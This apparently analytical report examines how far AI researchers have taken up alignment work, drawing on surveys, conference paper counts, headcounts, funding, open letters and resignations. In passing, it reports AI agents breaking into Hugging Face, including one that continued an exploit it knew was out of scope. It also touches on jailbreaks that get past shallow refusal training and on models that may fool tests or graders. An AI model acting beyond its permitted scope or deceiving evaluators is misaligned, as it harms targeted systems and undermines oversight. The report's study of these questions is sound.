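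The remark about funding is secondhand. An intelligence explosion is also a more exotic subject than alignment, so alignment research may well carry less stigma.

Advocates have mostly responded by offering funding. Gates ended the Stanford talk by pointing researchers to three funders. One of them, the FTX Future Fund, collapsed five months later along with the cryptocurrency exchange behind it.

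Company researchers have incentives too. Participants told Field and colleagues that people who strongly believe in rapid progress tend to leave academia for companies. Skeptics among them added that companies have reason to exaggerate because they depend on investors. In the Palisade series, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind invited viewers to be suspicious of her because a lab pays her salary.

The divide may be between a few leading companies and everyone else rather than between industry and universities. The academics in Gates's study were only slightly more likely than industry researchers to accept both arguments. Karanam reports that about 3% of researchers in both academia and industry named existential risk as their main worry in 2024.

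### Ordinary progress will solve it

One of the most common objections to the alignment argument was that researchers would solve the problem in the normal course of developing AI. Others thought that testing would catch failures before release, that designers wouldn't choose harmful goals, or that alignment needn't be perfect. Some said that people also have alignment problems with one another and that society copes.

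Gates found the appeal to normal progress puzzling, because progress depends on who builds the systems and what they are trying to achieve. Oversight is harder if a machine reasons better than its supervisor and can deceive them. People also disagree with one another, but most have limited power and all share a biology, whereas an advanced AI might be very powerful and have much stranger values.

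These arguments are about future machines, and a researcher could reasonably have found them speculative in 2022. In Field's survey, 35% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". The share was 15% among people familiar with scalable oversight and 41% among the others. Here too, worry may have led people to learn about the topic, as much as the reverse.

By 2026, doubts that ordinary progress would solve alignment had reached the companies expected to make that progress. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring" well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused parts of its work on its most advanced models. Pachocki left open the possibility that ordinary methods will work if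 companies slow down. But his statement is hard to reconcile with the assumption that safety will keep up on its own, and it should carry some weight with researchers who had relied on the companies to handle safety.

### Compared with what?

Seventeen of Gates's interviewees said they were more worried about people misusing AI than about misaligned AI, and 11 said other large-scale risks were more dangerous. Russia invaded Ukraine partway through the interviews, and some researchers mentioned nuclear war.

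Gates answered that even a small probability of extinction deserves attention because so much is at stake, including all future generations. This is a strong argument that the problem is important, but it gives a researcher no reason to rate the work above her own field if she can't see how it would change that probability. Gates's point that few people work on alignment is more directly relevant to the value rating.

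Researchers also know their own field far better than they know alignment. Someone in computer vision can probably name the next three experiments worth running in her area and guess which will succeed. If all she knows about alignment is a thought experiment about a chief executive, she will tend to favor vision, even if she fully accepts the argument.

More capable AI has given alignment researchers real failures to study, which may have made their work more valuable, but it has presumably made work on coding agents or scientific models more valuable too. That could be one reason why the typical respondent in 2023 still rated work on alignment no higher than "as valuable" as work on other problems in AI.

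The interviews can't show which of these reasons matters most, because Gates asked researchers whether they would work on alignment, not how valuable they thought it was compared with other problems. AI Impacts could find out fairly easily by adding an open question, "Why?", after the value rating for a few hundred randomly chosen participants.

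## Papers, people and money spent on alignment research

In 2026 about one in twelve papers accepted at the leading machine-learning conferences dealt with AI safety, compared with one in 300 in 2019. What researchers work on is stronger evidence of their priorities than a survey answer, because time spent on safety can't be spent on something else. But how much their behavior has changed depends heavily on which work is counted, because "alignment" now also covers much of the routine work of making chatbots useful.

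### Safety papers at three conferences

*How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong in 2026, gives yearly figures. It covers all 55,794 papers that ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS accepted from 2019 onward, except those at NeurIPS 2026. A language model read each title and abstract and put the paper in one of four classes: AI safety, truthfulness and reliability, ethics and fairness, or general capabilities. The safety class covers only misaligned systems and risks from the most advanced models, so a paper about racial bias in lending software would normally go under ethics.

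| Conference year | Papers on safety | Safety's share | Papers on all subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 0.3% | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 26 | 0.7% | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 31 | 0.7% | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 48 | 1.0% | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 101 | 1.5% | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 8.3% | 11,979 |

Some increase was inevitable because the conferences grew. ICLR received 19,525 submissions for 2026, 68% more than the year before, according to its fact sheet (ICLR, 2026). But the total number of accepted papers rose only 4.4-fold between 2019 and 2026. If safety had kept its 2019 share, there would have been 40 safety papers in 2026, not 999. The 2019 figure is so small that a handful of misclassified papers would change the growth rate a lot. They would have little effect on the growth since 2022, when there were 48 safety papers.

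In the ESPAI, 68% of respondents already wanted safety research to have higher priority in 2022, when only 1% of accepted papers were about it. Over the next two years the share of papers quadrupled while opinion hardly changed, so something other than a change in opinion probably set off the growth.

OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in late 2022 is the likeliest cause of the increase. University groups could then study failures in a system that millions of people used, and companies and funders had new reasons to care about those failures. Several of Gates's interviewees had asked for this kind of concrete example. A project started in 2023 would often reach a conference in 2024, when the share nearly tripled.

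The growth in safety research should have satisfied any ESPAI respondents who wanted only a little more of it, but the share who wanted more did not fall. Either many respondents want safety research to get much more than 4% of the field's effort, or they don't really know how much it gets.

Researchers outside the specialist organizations wrote most of the new papers. The analysts searched the full texts for affiliations with known safety organizations and for acknowledgments of safety funders. They found such a link in 5 of the 9 papers from 2019 and in 150 of the 954 papers from 2026 whose text they could retrieve, so the number of papers without a link rose from 4 to about 800. They estimate that the search missed about 10% of affiliations. Correcting for this would raise the specialist share in 2026 from 16% to about 17%.

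This analysis is the best single piece of evidence that mainstream researchers have taken up safety work. Because it tracks papers rather than people, it can't show whether established researchers switched topics or newcomers chose safety from the start.

The series also leaves out workshop papers, preprints, company reports and blog posts, where much safety research appears. It therefore measures only how much safety work the main conferences publish.

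### Safety articles across all of AI

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project at Georgetown University, counts articles from all AI research, including applications in fields such as medicine, if their main subject is "ensuring that AI systems effectively perform their intended functions with minimal adverse side effects" in real use. ETO calls this definition "broad by design". It covers alignment with human intentions and badly specified rewards, but also explainability, bias, and image classifiers that fail on noisy pictures. Work that only makes AI more accurate doesn't usually count, and neither do polls of researchers, so the ESPAI papers fall outside the definition.

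To apply this rule to millions of articles, ETO's staff labeled a sample by hand. They then wrote simple rules, many based on keywords, and kept those that were right at least 74% of the time. They used these rules to roughly label a much larger set of articles, then trained a classifier on those labels. The classifier wrongly includes some articles and misses others, and ETO describes its counts as estimates.

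| Period | Safety articles | Share of AI research |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 to 2022 | About 30,000 | 2% |
| 2018 to 2023 | About 45,000 | About 2% |
| 2019 to 2024 | About 56,000 (calculated) | Roughly 3% (calculated) |

The first two rows come from ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* and *Still a drop in the bucket*. The yearly number of articles roughly quadrupled in each period, growing by 315% and 312%, but AI research as a whole was also growing quickly.

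The last row is calculated from separately published figures. ETO's *AI safety* page lists 11,829 articles with American authors and gives their share as 21%, which implies about 56,000 AI safety articles in total. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* describes nearly 200,000 articles on AI in medicine as roughly 10% of all English-language AI research, which implies about two million AI articles in total. Dividing 56,000 by two million gives 2.8%.

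That apparent rise could come from changes in the data. American authors contributed to 30% of the 45,000 articles in the 2018 to 2023 count, or about 13,500. The later window has only 11,829 such articles, even though it replaces an early year with a later one and the field is growing. ETO improved its records of authors' affiliations between the two releases, so they aren't comparable.

The steady 2% is weaker evidence of a standstill than it looks, because each figure combines six years and the first two periods share five of them. Combining years can hide a large rise. The conference papers' combined share for 2019 to 2024 was 1.9%, but their yearly share rose from 0.3% to 4.2%. ETO's first two counts also stop before 2024, when the conferences had their biggest jump. So the two sources don't contradict each other, although AI research in general may well have changed less than the conferences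 that the ESPAI samples.

In the 2018 to 2023 count, safety articles averaged 28 citations, compared with 16 for AI articles in general. Between 2019 and 2024, the number of safety articles grew by 66% in the United States, 365% in China and 1,481% in India, though American authors still contributed to more articles than authors from any other country.

Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* notes that "AI safety" once referred mainly to existential risks and has widened to include issues such as bias, a change that some people in the field welcome and others criticize. ETO uses the broader meaning, and a narrower definition would have produced a share below 2%.

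### How "alignment" came to include chatbot training

A language model trained only to predict text is awkward to use as an assistant because it may answer a question with another question. Companies correct this in a stage called post-training. In a common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of replies and choose the better one. Companies train a second model to predict these choices, then train the chatbot to produce replies that the second model scores highly.

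Researchers call this process alignment, with some justification, since its purpose is to make the system do what people want. But preference training doesn't solve Russell's problem, because the system is still optimizing a stand-in for what people want, in this case a prediction of which reply a rater would choose. If raters prefer confident answers, the chatbot can raise its score by sounding confident when it is wrong.

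Some research on post-training addresses that weakness, and some only makes a product more pleasant to use. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), for example, is hard to classify. It proposes a way to train language models on conflicting preferences. Its keywords include "AI Safety", but its subject area is large language models. A search for "alignment" would find it, but a search for "jailbreak" would probably miss it, and a count by subject area would leave it out.

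PIRA Blog's *What ICLR 2026 Is Really About* (2026) sorted the conference's 5,410 posters into overlapping topics. Jailbreaks are prompts that get a chatbot to break its own rules, and red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.

| What the search looked for | Posters | Share of all posters |
|---|---|---|
| Safety, alignment or jailbreaks, in any paper | 953 | 17.6% |
| Alignment, RLHF or preference training, in language-model papers | 503 | 9.3% |
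| Safety, jailbreaks or red-teaming, in language-model papers | 225 | 4.2% |

The broadest search gives a share more than four times as large as the narrowest, for the same conference and year. Someone could quote the first row to show that the field has embraced alignment, or the last to show that it has neglected it. PIRA Blog doesn't list its search terms, so nobody can check the individual counts, but a gap this large would probably remain with different terms.

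Authors' own choices give a figure in between. They must pick one main area when they submit a paper to ICLR. According to *ICLR 2026 Submission Storm*, a forum user's analysis of 19,658 submissions (root, 2025), 1,512 (7.7%) were in the area for alignment, fairness and safety. This was the fourth most common choice, well behind foundation models, including language models, at 20.2%. The category includes fairness, which inflates the share, but it leaves out alignment papers that were filed under language models or reinforcement learning.

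Conference statistics don't show how many papers are about alignment. NeurIPS groups safety with fairness, interpretability, privacy and strategic behavior in one subject area. The NeurIPS (2025) fact sheet lists 21,575 submissions and 5,290 accepted papers without dividing them by subject.

Research on today's chatbots can bear directly on the alignment problem. A paper by Qi, Panda and colleagues, one of three that ICLR (2025) named outstanding, found that safety training mostly changes the first few words of a model's reply. The model learns to begin with a refusal, but an attacker who gets it past that opening can often obtain the harmful answer anyway. Training that reaches deeper into the reply made several common attacks less effective. A company would want this result for commercial reasons, but it is also a clear example of a system learning something shallower than its designers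 intended.

### The charge of safetywashing

In their 2024 paper *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues examined whether safety benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models' safety, measure anything separate from general ability. They tested dozens of language models on knowledge and reasoning and combined each model's results into one capability score. They then calculated how closely the scores on each safety benchmark followed the capability scores.

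Ren and colleagues found that scores on many AI safety benchmarks closely track models' general capabilities. One example is TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions. A larger model trained on more text tends to know more facts and so scores better, even if nobody has done any safety research on it. A company could then present an ordinary upgrade as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues called "safetywashing". They proposed that safety researchers concentrate on goals that general progress doesn't achieve by itself.

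It is fair to criticize a safety benchmark for closely tracking general capability when the benchmark is used to show the effect of safety research. The correlation is weaker evidence that the measured property is unimportant. For example, a model that understands instructions better will misread them less often, which makes users safer. A close correlation does suggest that a year of a safety researcher's work would add little to what the next upgrade will bring. That is a reason to give the work a low value rating, but not to give the property a low importance rating.

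Some alignment researchers deliberately look for methods that improve both safety and capability. Arb Research's third annual review of technical AI safety describes this as a search for "negative alignment taxes". The advantage is that companies would adopt such methods without any pressure. Ren and colleagues' standard would make these methods look suspect, so it can rule out useful work as well as relabeled capabilities work.

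Researchers also disagree about whether benchmark scores will keep improving with capability. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* reports that Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, sees leading models becoming more aligned with each generation. He also said that researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode" because the models aren't really superhuman yet. Scores could stop improving once a model can recognize the test or mislead its graders.

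Ren and other researchers followed up in 2025 with MASK, a benchmark that separates honesty from accuracy. It first establishes what a model believes, then pressures it to say something else. Larger models were more accurate but not more honest. This supports the original complaint, because a test that mixed the two would have shown steady progress. It also shows that researchers can build a safety measure that general progress doesn't automatically improve.

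The relabeling of ordinary progress as safety work has become a more important issue as researchers have turned to testing models. In PIRA Blog's count, 1,005 of the 2,260 language-model papers at ICLR 2026 involved evaluation or benchmarks, more than involved reasoning. But Ren and colleagues studied benchmarks, not publications, so their result doesn't show how many safety papers merely relabel ordinary progress.

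### How many people work on it

About 100 researchers worked full time on catastrophic risks from AI in 2018, when OpenAI introduced its first GPT model, according to an estimate in Transformer. By 2025 the number had grown sixfold.

The later figure matches a public tally from September 2025, which listed 70 technical AI safety organizations and estimated the staff of each from websites and searches. The 68 still active had about 620 full-time researchers. These included about 50 technical researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, 40 at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. A separate list had nearly 500 people in policy, governance and advocacy. An earlier version of the tally gave a figure of about 300 technical researchers for 2022.

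The figure of 100 for 2018 is harder to check. The listed groups that existed by then add up to 134 people using the sizes in the tally, but most of those sizes are recent estimates. Many of the groups were probably smaller in 2018, so 100 is plausible.

The tally counts people at organizations known for safety, so it leaves out university researchers who study topics such as the robustness of language models in ordinary computer science departments. It also leaves out many Chinese groups. It counts 10 technical staff at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, but a member of the center put the number at about 18. It counts 15 people at OpenAI, while a partial list from Arb Research names 17 who work on safety there, though some may not work on it full time. The figure of 600 is therefore best read as a rough minimum for the number of specialists.

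Six hundred people would be about 3% of the nearly 20,000 authors AI Impacts invited to take the fourth ESPAI. This comparison is useful only for scale, because some specialists never publish at the venues the survey drew from.

The specialists also can't have written most of the papers. If each of the 999 safety papers accepted in 2026 had five authors, the author lists would contain about 5,000 names. Some people appear several times, but thousands of researchers have probably contributed to safety research without making it their main job. Organizers of informal safety meet-ups at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR reported between 150 and 300 participants per event in 2023 and 2024, which suggests a much smaller core.

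The headcount also depends on how broadly alignment is defined. Arb Research estimates that post-training teams across most AI companies employ more than 500 people on "iterative alignment", which means repeatedly adjusting a model's output until it behaves as intended. Adding them to the 600 specialists gives at least 1,100 people, although the two groups may overlap.

Arb Research also lists the assumptions under which this work could solve the alignment problem, including that models won't learn to deceive their trainers without practice, and that tuning a model toward what people want will also remove what they don't want. Many specialists doubt these assumptions. Whether the additional 500 people are working on the alignment problem or on product quality therefore depends partly on whether the assumptions are true, which nobody has settled.

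### Money and computing power

Philanthropic money is the easiest kind to trace. The LessWrong analysis of conference papers found that 120 of the roughly 2,300 safety papers with available text included thanks to Open Philanthropy, which also helped fund the ESPAI. The next two philanthropic funders were the Long-Term Future Fund, in 10 papers, and the Future of Life Institute, in 8. In February 2025 Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, invited proposals for technical safety research and expected to spend about $40 million on them. If a researcher costs $300,000 a year, including computing and overheads, $40 million would pay for about 130 researchers for a year, and 600 full-time researchers would cost $180 million a year.

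One foundation accounts for most of the philanthropic support visible in these papers, but about 95% of the papers don't mention it. Universities, governments and companies presumably funded most of those. One donor's money therefore doesn't seem to explain the growth at the conferences.

Government funding is more recent. The UK's AI Security Institute started the Alignment Project, an international fund, in July 2025 with £15 million, and companies and other governments joined it. The name suggests that officials now see the alignment problem as a subject in its own right. The £15 million would pay for about 65 researcher-years at the price above.

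Companies pay for much of the specialist staff, but their spending is harder to separate from ordinary development, because a team that makes a chatbot follow instructions improves both the product and, in the broad sense, its alignment. OpenAI made the clearest public commitment in July 2023, when it promised a new Superalignment team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years. The team's stated goal was to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher". The team broke up in May 2024, and Fortune reported that month that it had never received the promised computing power. Arb Research found several other safety teams at OpenAI, but none that the company had named as the Superalignment team's successor.

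This episode shows that announced budgets can be misleading. The 20% was a very inaccurate measure of OpenAI's commitment, and no one could have known this from the company's announcement alone.

Publications could be used instead of budgets to estimate how much effort companies put into safety. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* uses a language model to sort the titles of work from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind into safety, capabilities and other topics. It takes Google DeepMind's titles from an index of papers and the other two companies' titles from posts on their websites, so differences between the companies may reflect what each chooses to display. A more serious bias affects all three. Companies have commercial reasons to keep capabilities research secret and fewer reasons to hide safety research, so safety's share of published work is probably larger than its share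 of staff time.

### Adoption, relabeling or ordinary growth

The number of specialists has grown about as fast as the field. It rose sixfold from 2018 to 2025, or about 29% a year, and the number of papers accepted at the three conferences also grew by about 29% a year from 2019 to 2025. ETO's first two counts are consistent with this. Anyone who looked only at specialists, or only at AI research in general up to 2023, could reasonably conclude that safety research has grown because AI as a whole has.

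That explanation fails for the conferences after 2023, where safety's share of papers rose from 1.5% to 8.3%. But the rise could reflect a change in wording, since authors have an incentive to use fashionable terms if reviewers and funders like safety. A language model that sees only titles and abstracts may then count their papers as safety work.

The LessWrong analysis divides its safety papers into 17 topics, which makes it possible to test how much of the growth relabeling could explain. Alignment training, the topic most likely to contain ordinary chatbot work, has 457 papers. If all of them had appeared between 2024 and 2026 and none were really about safety, removing them would lower the share for those three years from 6.4% to 5.0%. That would still be more than five times the 0.9% share for 2019 to 2023, even with nothing removed from the earlier period.

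Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, is the largest topic, with 657 papers. Many researchers study it out of curiosity or to improve performance. Removing the interpretability papers in the same way leaves a share of 3.0%, still about three times the earlier one. Relabeling on this scale could therefore explain about half of the recent total but not the whole increase.

Another 783 papers concern adversarial robustness, red-teaming and safeguards. This work is mostly about people attacking or misusing AI systems, the kinds of harm that researchers rank highest in surveys. It is safety research, and some of it helps with alignment, but researchers can do it without accepting Russell's argument.

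The research closest to his worry about very capable machines is much rarer. The analysis has six topics that deal mainly with systems that might mislead, resist or outperform their supervisors, or with the theory of such systems:

| Topic | Papers, 2019 to 2026 |
|---|---|
| Scalable oversight | 164 |
| Monitoring | 53 |
| Scheming and deception | 34 |
| Agent foundations (the mathematical theory of goal-directed systems) | 27 |
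| Control | 9 |
| Model organisms (models that researchers train to misbehave so that they can study them) | 5 |

Together they have 292 papers. Even if all of these had appeared since 2024, they would make up only 0.9% of the papers accepted in those years. Some of the work on alignment training and interpretability belongs with them, so the true share is probably higher, but it is still well below the headline figure of 8.3%.

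Only nine papers at the three conferences in eight years were about control research, which looks for ways to get useful work out of a model that may be trying to undermine its users. Arb Research lists Redwood Research, the UK's AI Security Institute and the three leading AI companies among the groups that work on it. The conference count excludes their reports and blog posts, so for this topic it reflects where specialists publish more than how much work they do.

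## Public statements and disagreement among specialists

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter about slowing AI development. About as many conference authors had rated the importance of the alignment problem in the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, knew how many people it had invited and could report that about 85% of them didn't answer, but nobody knows how many employees read the letter and decided not to sign.

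Open letters, interviews and resignations are useful because some come from company staff, whom the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) reaches poorly, and many are more recent than the survey's last wave in December 2024. How informative they are depends on who could take part and exactly what participants endorsed.

### The statements of 2023 and 2025

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement saying that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the signers, as well as Hinton, Bengio and Russell. No leader of Meta signed. The organizers verified signers by email or personal contact and published only names they considered notable enough,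 so the list may omit less prominent researchers who agreed with the statement.

DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* pointed out that the one-sentence statement didn't explain what the risks were, how severe they were or who should reduce them. Someone worried mainly about terrorists using AI to build viruses could sign it without considering alignment. So could someone who put the chance of extinction at 1% and considered that too high. A signature therefore shows that the signer rates a subject broader than the alignment problem as highly important, but not how they rate the difficulty or value of alignment work.

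The statement doesn't seem to have made alarm more common in the field. In the ESPAI that followed in October 2023, a smaller share of conference authors than in 2022 gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a stronger statement, calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* reports more than 1,000 signers, including Hinton, Bengio, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and Prince Harry and Meghan. The Center for AI Safety later counted over 50,000. AI Impacts invited nearly 20,000 authors to the fourth wave of its survey, so even if all of them had signed, at least three fifths of the signers would be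 other people.

Signers did endorse a claim relevant to alignment, since the condition implies that no such consensus exists yet. But they may have understood the demand in different ways. Russell told reporters that it wasn't "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a proposal to require adequate safety measures, while other signers may well have wanted an actual prohibition.

LeCun signed the 2015 letter on beneficial AI. Ten years later, he called Amodei "intellectually dishonest" for warning about advanced AI while building it, and thought current language models were headed for a dead end. He was disputing the urgency of the problem, which is consistent with signing the letter, since it asked only for research.

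### Research priorities from Singapore

Statements of this kind don't require anyone to choose between research topics, though the Singapore Consensus comes closer. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) wrote it after a conference in Singapore in May 2026, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. They describe it as a scientific consensus on research priorities, "not a policy document". The contributors include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei, and people from government safety institutes in several countries.

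The list of priorities includes loss of control over AI, along with cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, child safety, mental health, the reliability of AI agents, and models that anyone can download. Under loss of control, the contributors want tests that still work when a model realizes it is being tested, and ways to check the AI systems that companies now use to supervise other AI systems. Both are close to the core of alignment research.

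The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities came out of a meeting of people who already thought AI safety deserved their time. They ranked safety problems against one another and not against the rest of AI, so the document doesn't show how much the field as a whole values safety work. It does show that researchers from competing companies and competing countries can agree on what needs studying.

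The contributors also wrote that developers could have prevented many recent incidents with existing methods, and that better methods aren't enough without incentives to use them. If so, part of the problem is that developers don't use the methods they have, and another year of research would do less good than the problem's importance suggests.

### The staff letter of July 2026

The staff letter *Pacing the Frontier* said that companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the letter didn't ask any company to slow down immediately.

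In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi reproduces a count of signers at the three largest contributors, alongside the number of employees each had on LinkedIn.

| Company | Share who signed | Employees on LinkedIn | Signers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | About 5,600 | 546 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | About 10,500 | 350 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | About 10,200 | 199 |

This is more informative than most open letters because it has a denominator, even a rough one. It still can't reveal how many employees agreed, because

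share who signed = share who agree × share of those in agreement who sign

The 9.8% signing rate at Anthropic could mean that everyone agreed and one in ten signed, or that a fifth agreed and half of them signed. The fivefold difference between Anthropic and Google DeepMind could come from different opinions, or Anthropic's staff may have found it easy to sign because their chief executive and several co-founders had. The totals also mix researchers with other staff. A copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) posted as *Pacing the Frontier* includes a recruiter and an account executive.

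In that copy, 267 of the 1,134 signers (24%) were anonymous. They had little to fear from agreeing with the letter, though, since both Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed it.

The named signers gave different reasons. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes Danny Sawyer of Google, who thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but preferred having a plan to panicking in a crisis. John Schulman of Thinking Machines mainly wanted to build shared awareness, and preferred that the companies design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government stepped in. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world must coordinate to slow down in order to survive.

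Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of superintelligence, complained that a reader might take "emerging risks" to mean models that break out of test environments, while a signer might mean machines that replace humanity. The blogger thezvi agreed that the wording was as ambiguous as possible but approved of it because it let more people sign. The ambiguity also makes the signatures harder to interpret.

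Such a list does establish that a view has become respectable. An engineer who worries about losing control of AI can now point to her chief scientist's signature. But this respectability may not spread far. In 2025, two years after the heads of three leading companies signed the extinction statement, academics still told Field and colleagues that raising the idea of self-improving AI could damage someone's reputation.

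### Who speaks and who stays silent

The letter came out soon after the news that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, and Nolan connects the two. The break-in probably helped attract signatures, but Anthropic had already argued in June that the world needed tools to pace AI development. The AI researcher David Krueger also told Nolan that many signers probably felt "a general sense of uneasiness" that had several causes.

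Jacob Coxon, one of the signers, had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, so he was not a safety specialist. He resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives". According to *AI insiders fear extinction* (Hall, 2026), he told Wired that incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in had helped spur him to speak, but he stressed that the problem was broader.

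Coxon also claimed that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that many executives and senior researchers tone this down in the press. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected statements from nine people, including Coxon, over the following 72 hours. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%, and wrote that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. His colleague Anna Wang called such fears "a common sentiment amongst my peers".

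The resignation seems to have changed how bluntly people spoke more than what they believed. Coxon, Hubinger and Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, three of the nine, had already signed the July letter. Alex Turner, another of the nine, had worked on preventing such a disaster at Google DeepMind until he left in June. Coxon, Wang and Turner described the fear as widespread among researchers, but people's colleagues and friends often share their views. Anthropic replied that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", according to City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push*.

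Speaking out can damage an insider's career. AIWI, an initiative that supports whistleblowers in AI, followed six insiders who had raised concerns under their own names. Three founded organizations that work on AI accountability, one still works for the company concerned, and one won legal vindication but can't find work. AIWI also found sixteen cases in the year to February 2026 in which insiders went to journalists anonymously. The risks keep some worried employees quiet, which makes concern look less common than it is. Contented employees have hardly any reason to post about it, which makes concern look more common. Nobody has measured either bias.

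Palisade Research's interviews, also from September, have the same problem. SMARTmania reports that the people who accepted were mostly those who had something to say, and that Palisade has published 12 of the 22 conversations it recorded. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared humanity's chance of extinction to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance at 10% or more, which he considered absurdly high.

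Nanda's minimum is the same as the median answer in the 2024 ESPAI, whose respondents came from a much wider pool and answered alone. The interviews sound more alarming than a survey table partly because a person is speaking. Irving's estimate is unusual, since only about a quarter of the 2024 respondents gave 25% or more.

Security specialists mostly saw a familiar kind of problem in the same incidents. Artem Dinaburg of the security company Trail of Bits told Hall that these had "generally been security incidents", and that better security practices may be a more attainable place to start than alignment, which looked much harder to him. Anthropic first described three break-ins by its own models as mainly operational failures, but in September, after finding a fourth, it put more emphasis on the models' recklessness. Researchers who agree on the facts of an incident can still disagree about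 whether it is evidence for Russell's argument.

All four ESPAI waves took place before these events. The small Cybernews poll came after the break-in and the resignation, and its respondents still put malicious use ahead of misalignment.

### An accusation that accelerationists could sign

In a statement published on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety began with the company's own warnings about self-improving AI, accused it of racing to build such systems first, and concluded that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". At least 80 prominent people signed the statement, according to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026).

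They included Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and the Turing Award winner Judea Pearl, but also Guillaume Verdon, a leading advocate of accelerationism, the movement to advance AI as fast as possible. Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026) names Verdon and notes that the statement is an accusation about the company's conduct, not a technical test of its models.

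Such different people could sign because the charges covered different concerns. One charge was that Anthropic had weakened its safety policy in February by dropping a promise to pause on its own if its safeguards fell short, as Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* describes. Another was that it had "lobbied for self-serving regulation". A safety researcher could sign mainly because of the abandoned promise, and an accelerationist mainly because of the lobbying. Neither would have to think that alignment is important, hard or worth working on, so the signatures are almost no evidence of opinion on those three questions.

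### Why some specialists have become more optimistic

Nearly all specialists take the alignment problem seriously, but they disagree about how difficult it is. Chris Olah, an Anthropic co-founder, has drawn the possible difficulties on a scale from trivial, through the steam engine and the Apollo program, to P versus NP (a famous open question in computer science) and impossible. A conference author who answers "harder" in the ESPAI could mean almost any point on this scale.

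Some specialists have recently come to see alignment as easier than they had thought. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his safety job in December 2025 because he expected current methods to be enough and saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. In January David Dalrymple, a program director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment.

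Their optimism rests partly on how developers now build AI. In 2019 researchers such as Russell and LeCun were still debating whether a machine could ever learn human values. The leading systems then learned by trial and error in simulated worlds. AlphaGo Zero, for instance, mastered the board game Go by playing millions of games against itself, which taught it nothing about what people care about. Language models are first trained on huge amounts of human writing, and Garriga-Alonso thinks they therefore understand human values "fairly innately".

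However, an AI system can understand a value without acting on it. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) quotes an agent that took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The agent noted that the exploit was "outside intended scope" but continued, partly because other agents were doing the same. It knew roughly what its designers wanted, which once seemed the hardest part of alignment to achieve.

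The optimists' other main argument is that developers can make mistakes and recover. In the 2010s many people in the field feared that the first very powerful system would seize a decisive advantage, so its designers would have to align it correctly at the first attempt. Garriga-Alonso thinks this won't happen, because new models cost a lot, improve fairly slowly during training and have so far advanced smoothly from one version to the next. Jan Leike of Anthropic expects to improve safeguards step by step along with the models.

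Researchers also have better tools for learning from failure. They train small "model organisms" to misbehave, then test which methods correct them. Dalrymple is hopeful about using trusted but weaker models to oversee stronger ones. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, says that basic versions of this have worked better than he expected, but that people have put less effort into it than he hoped.

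Garriga-Alonso's departure shows how believing alignment is easier can lead a researcher to place less value on work on it. If he thinks present methods will probably succeed, he has reason to expect little benefit from more speculative research, however important success is.

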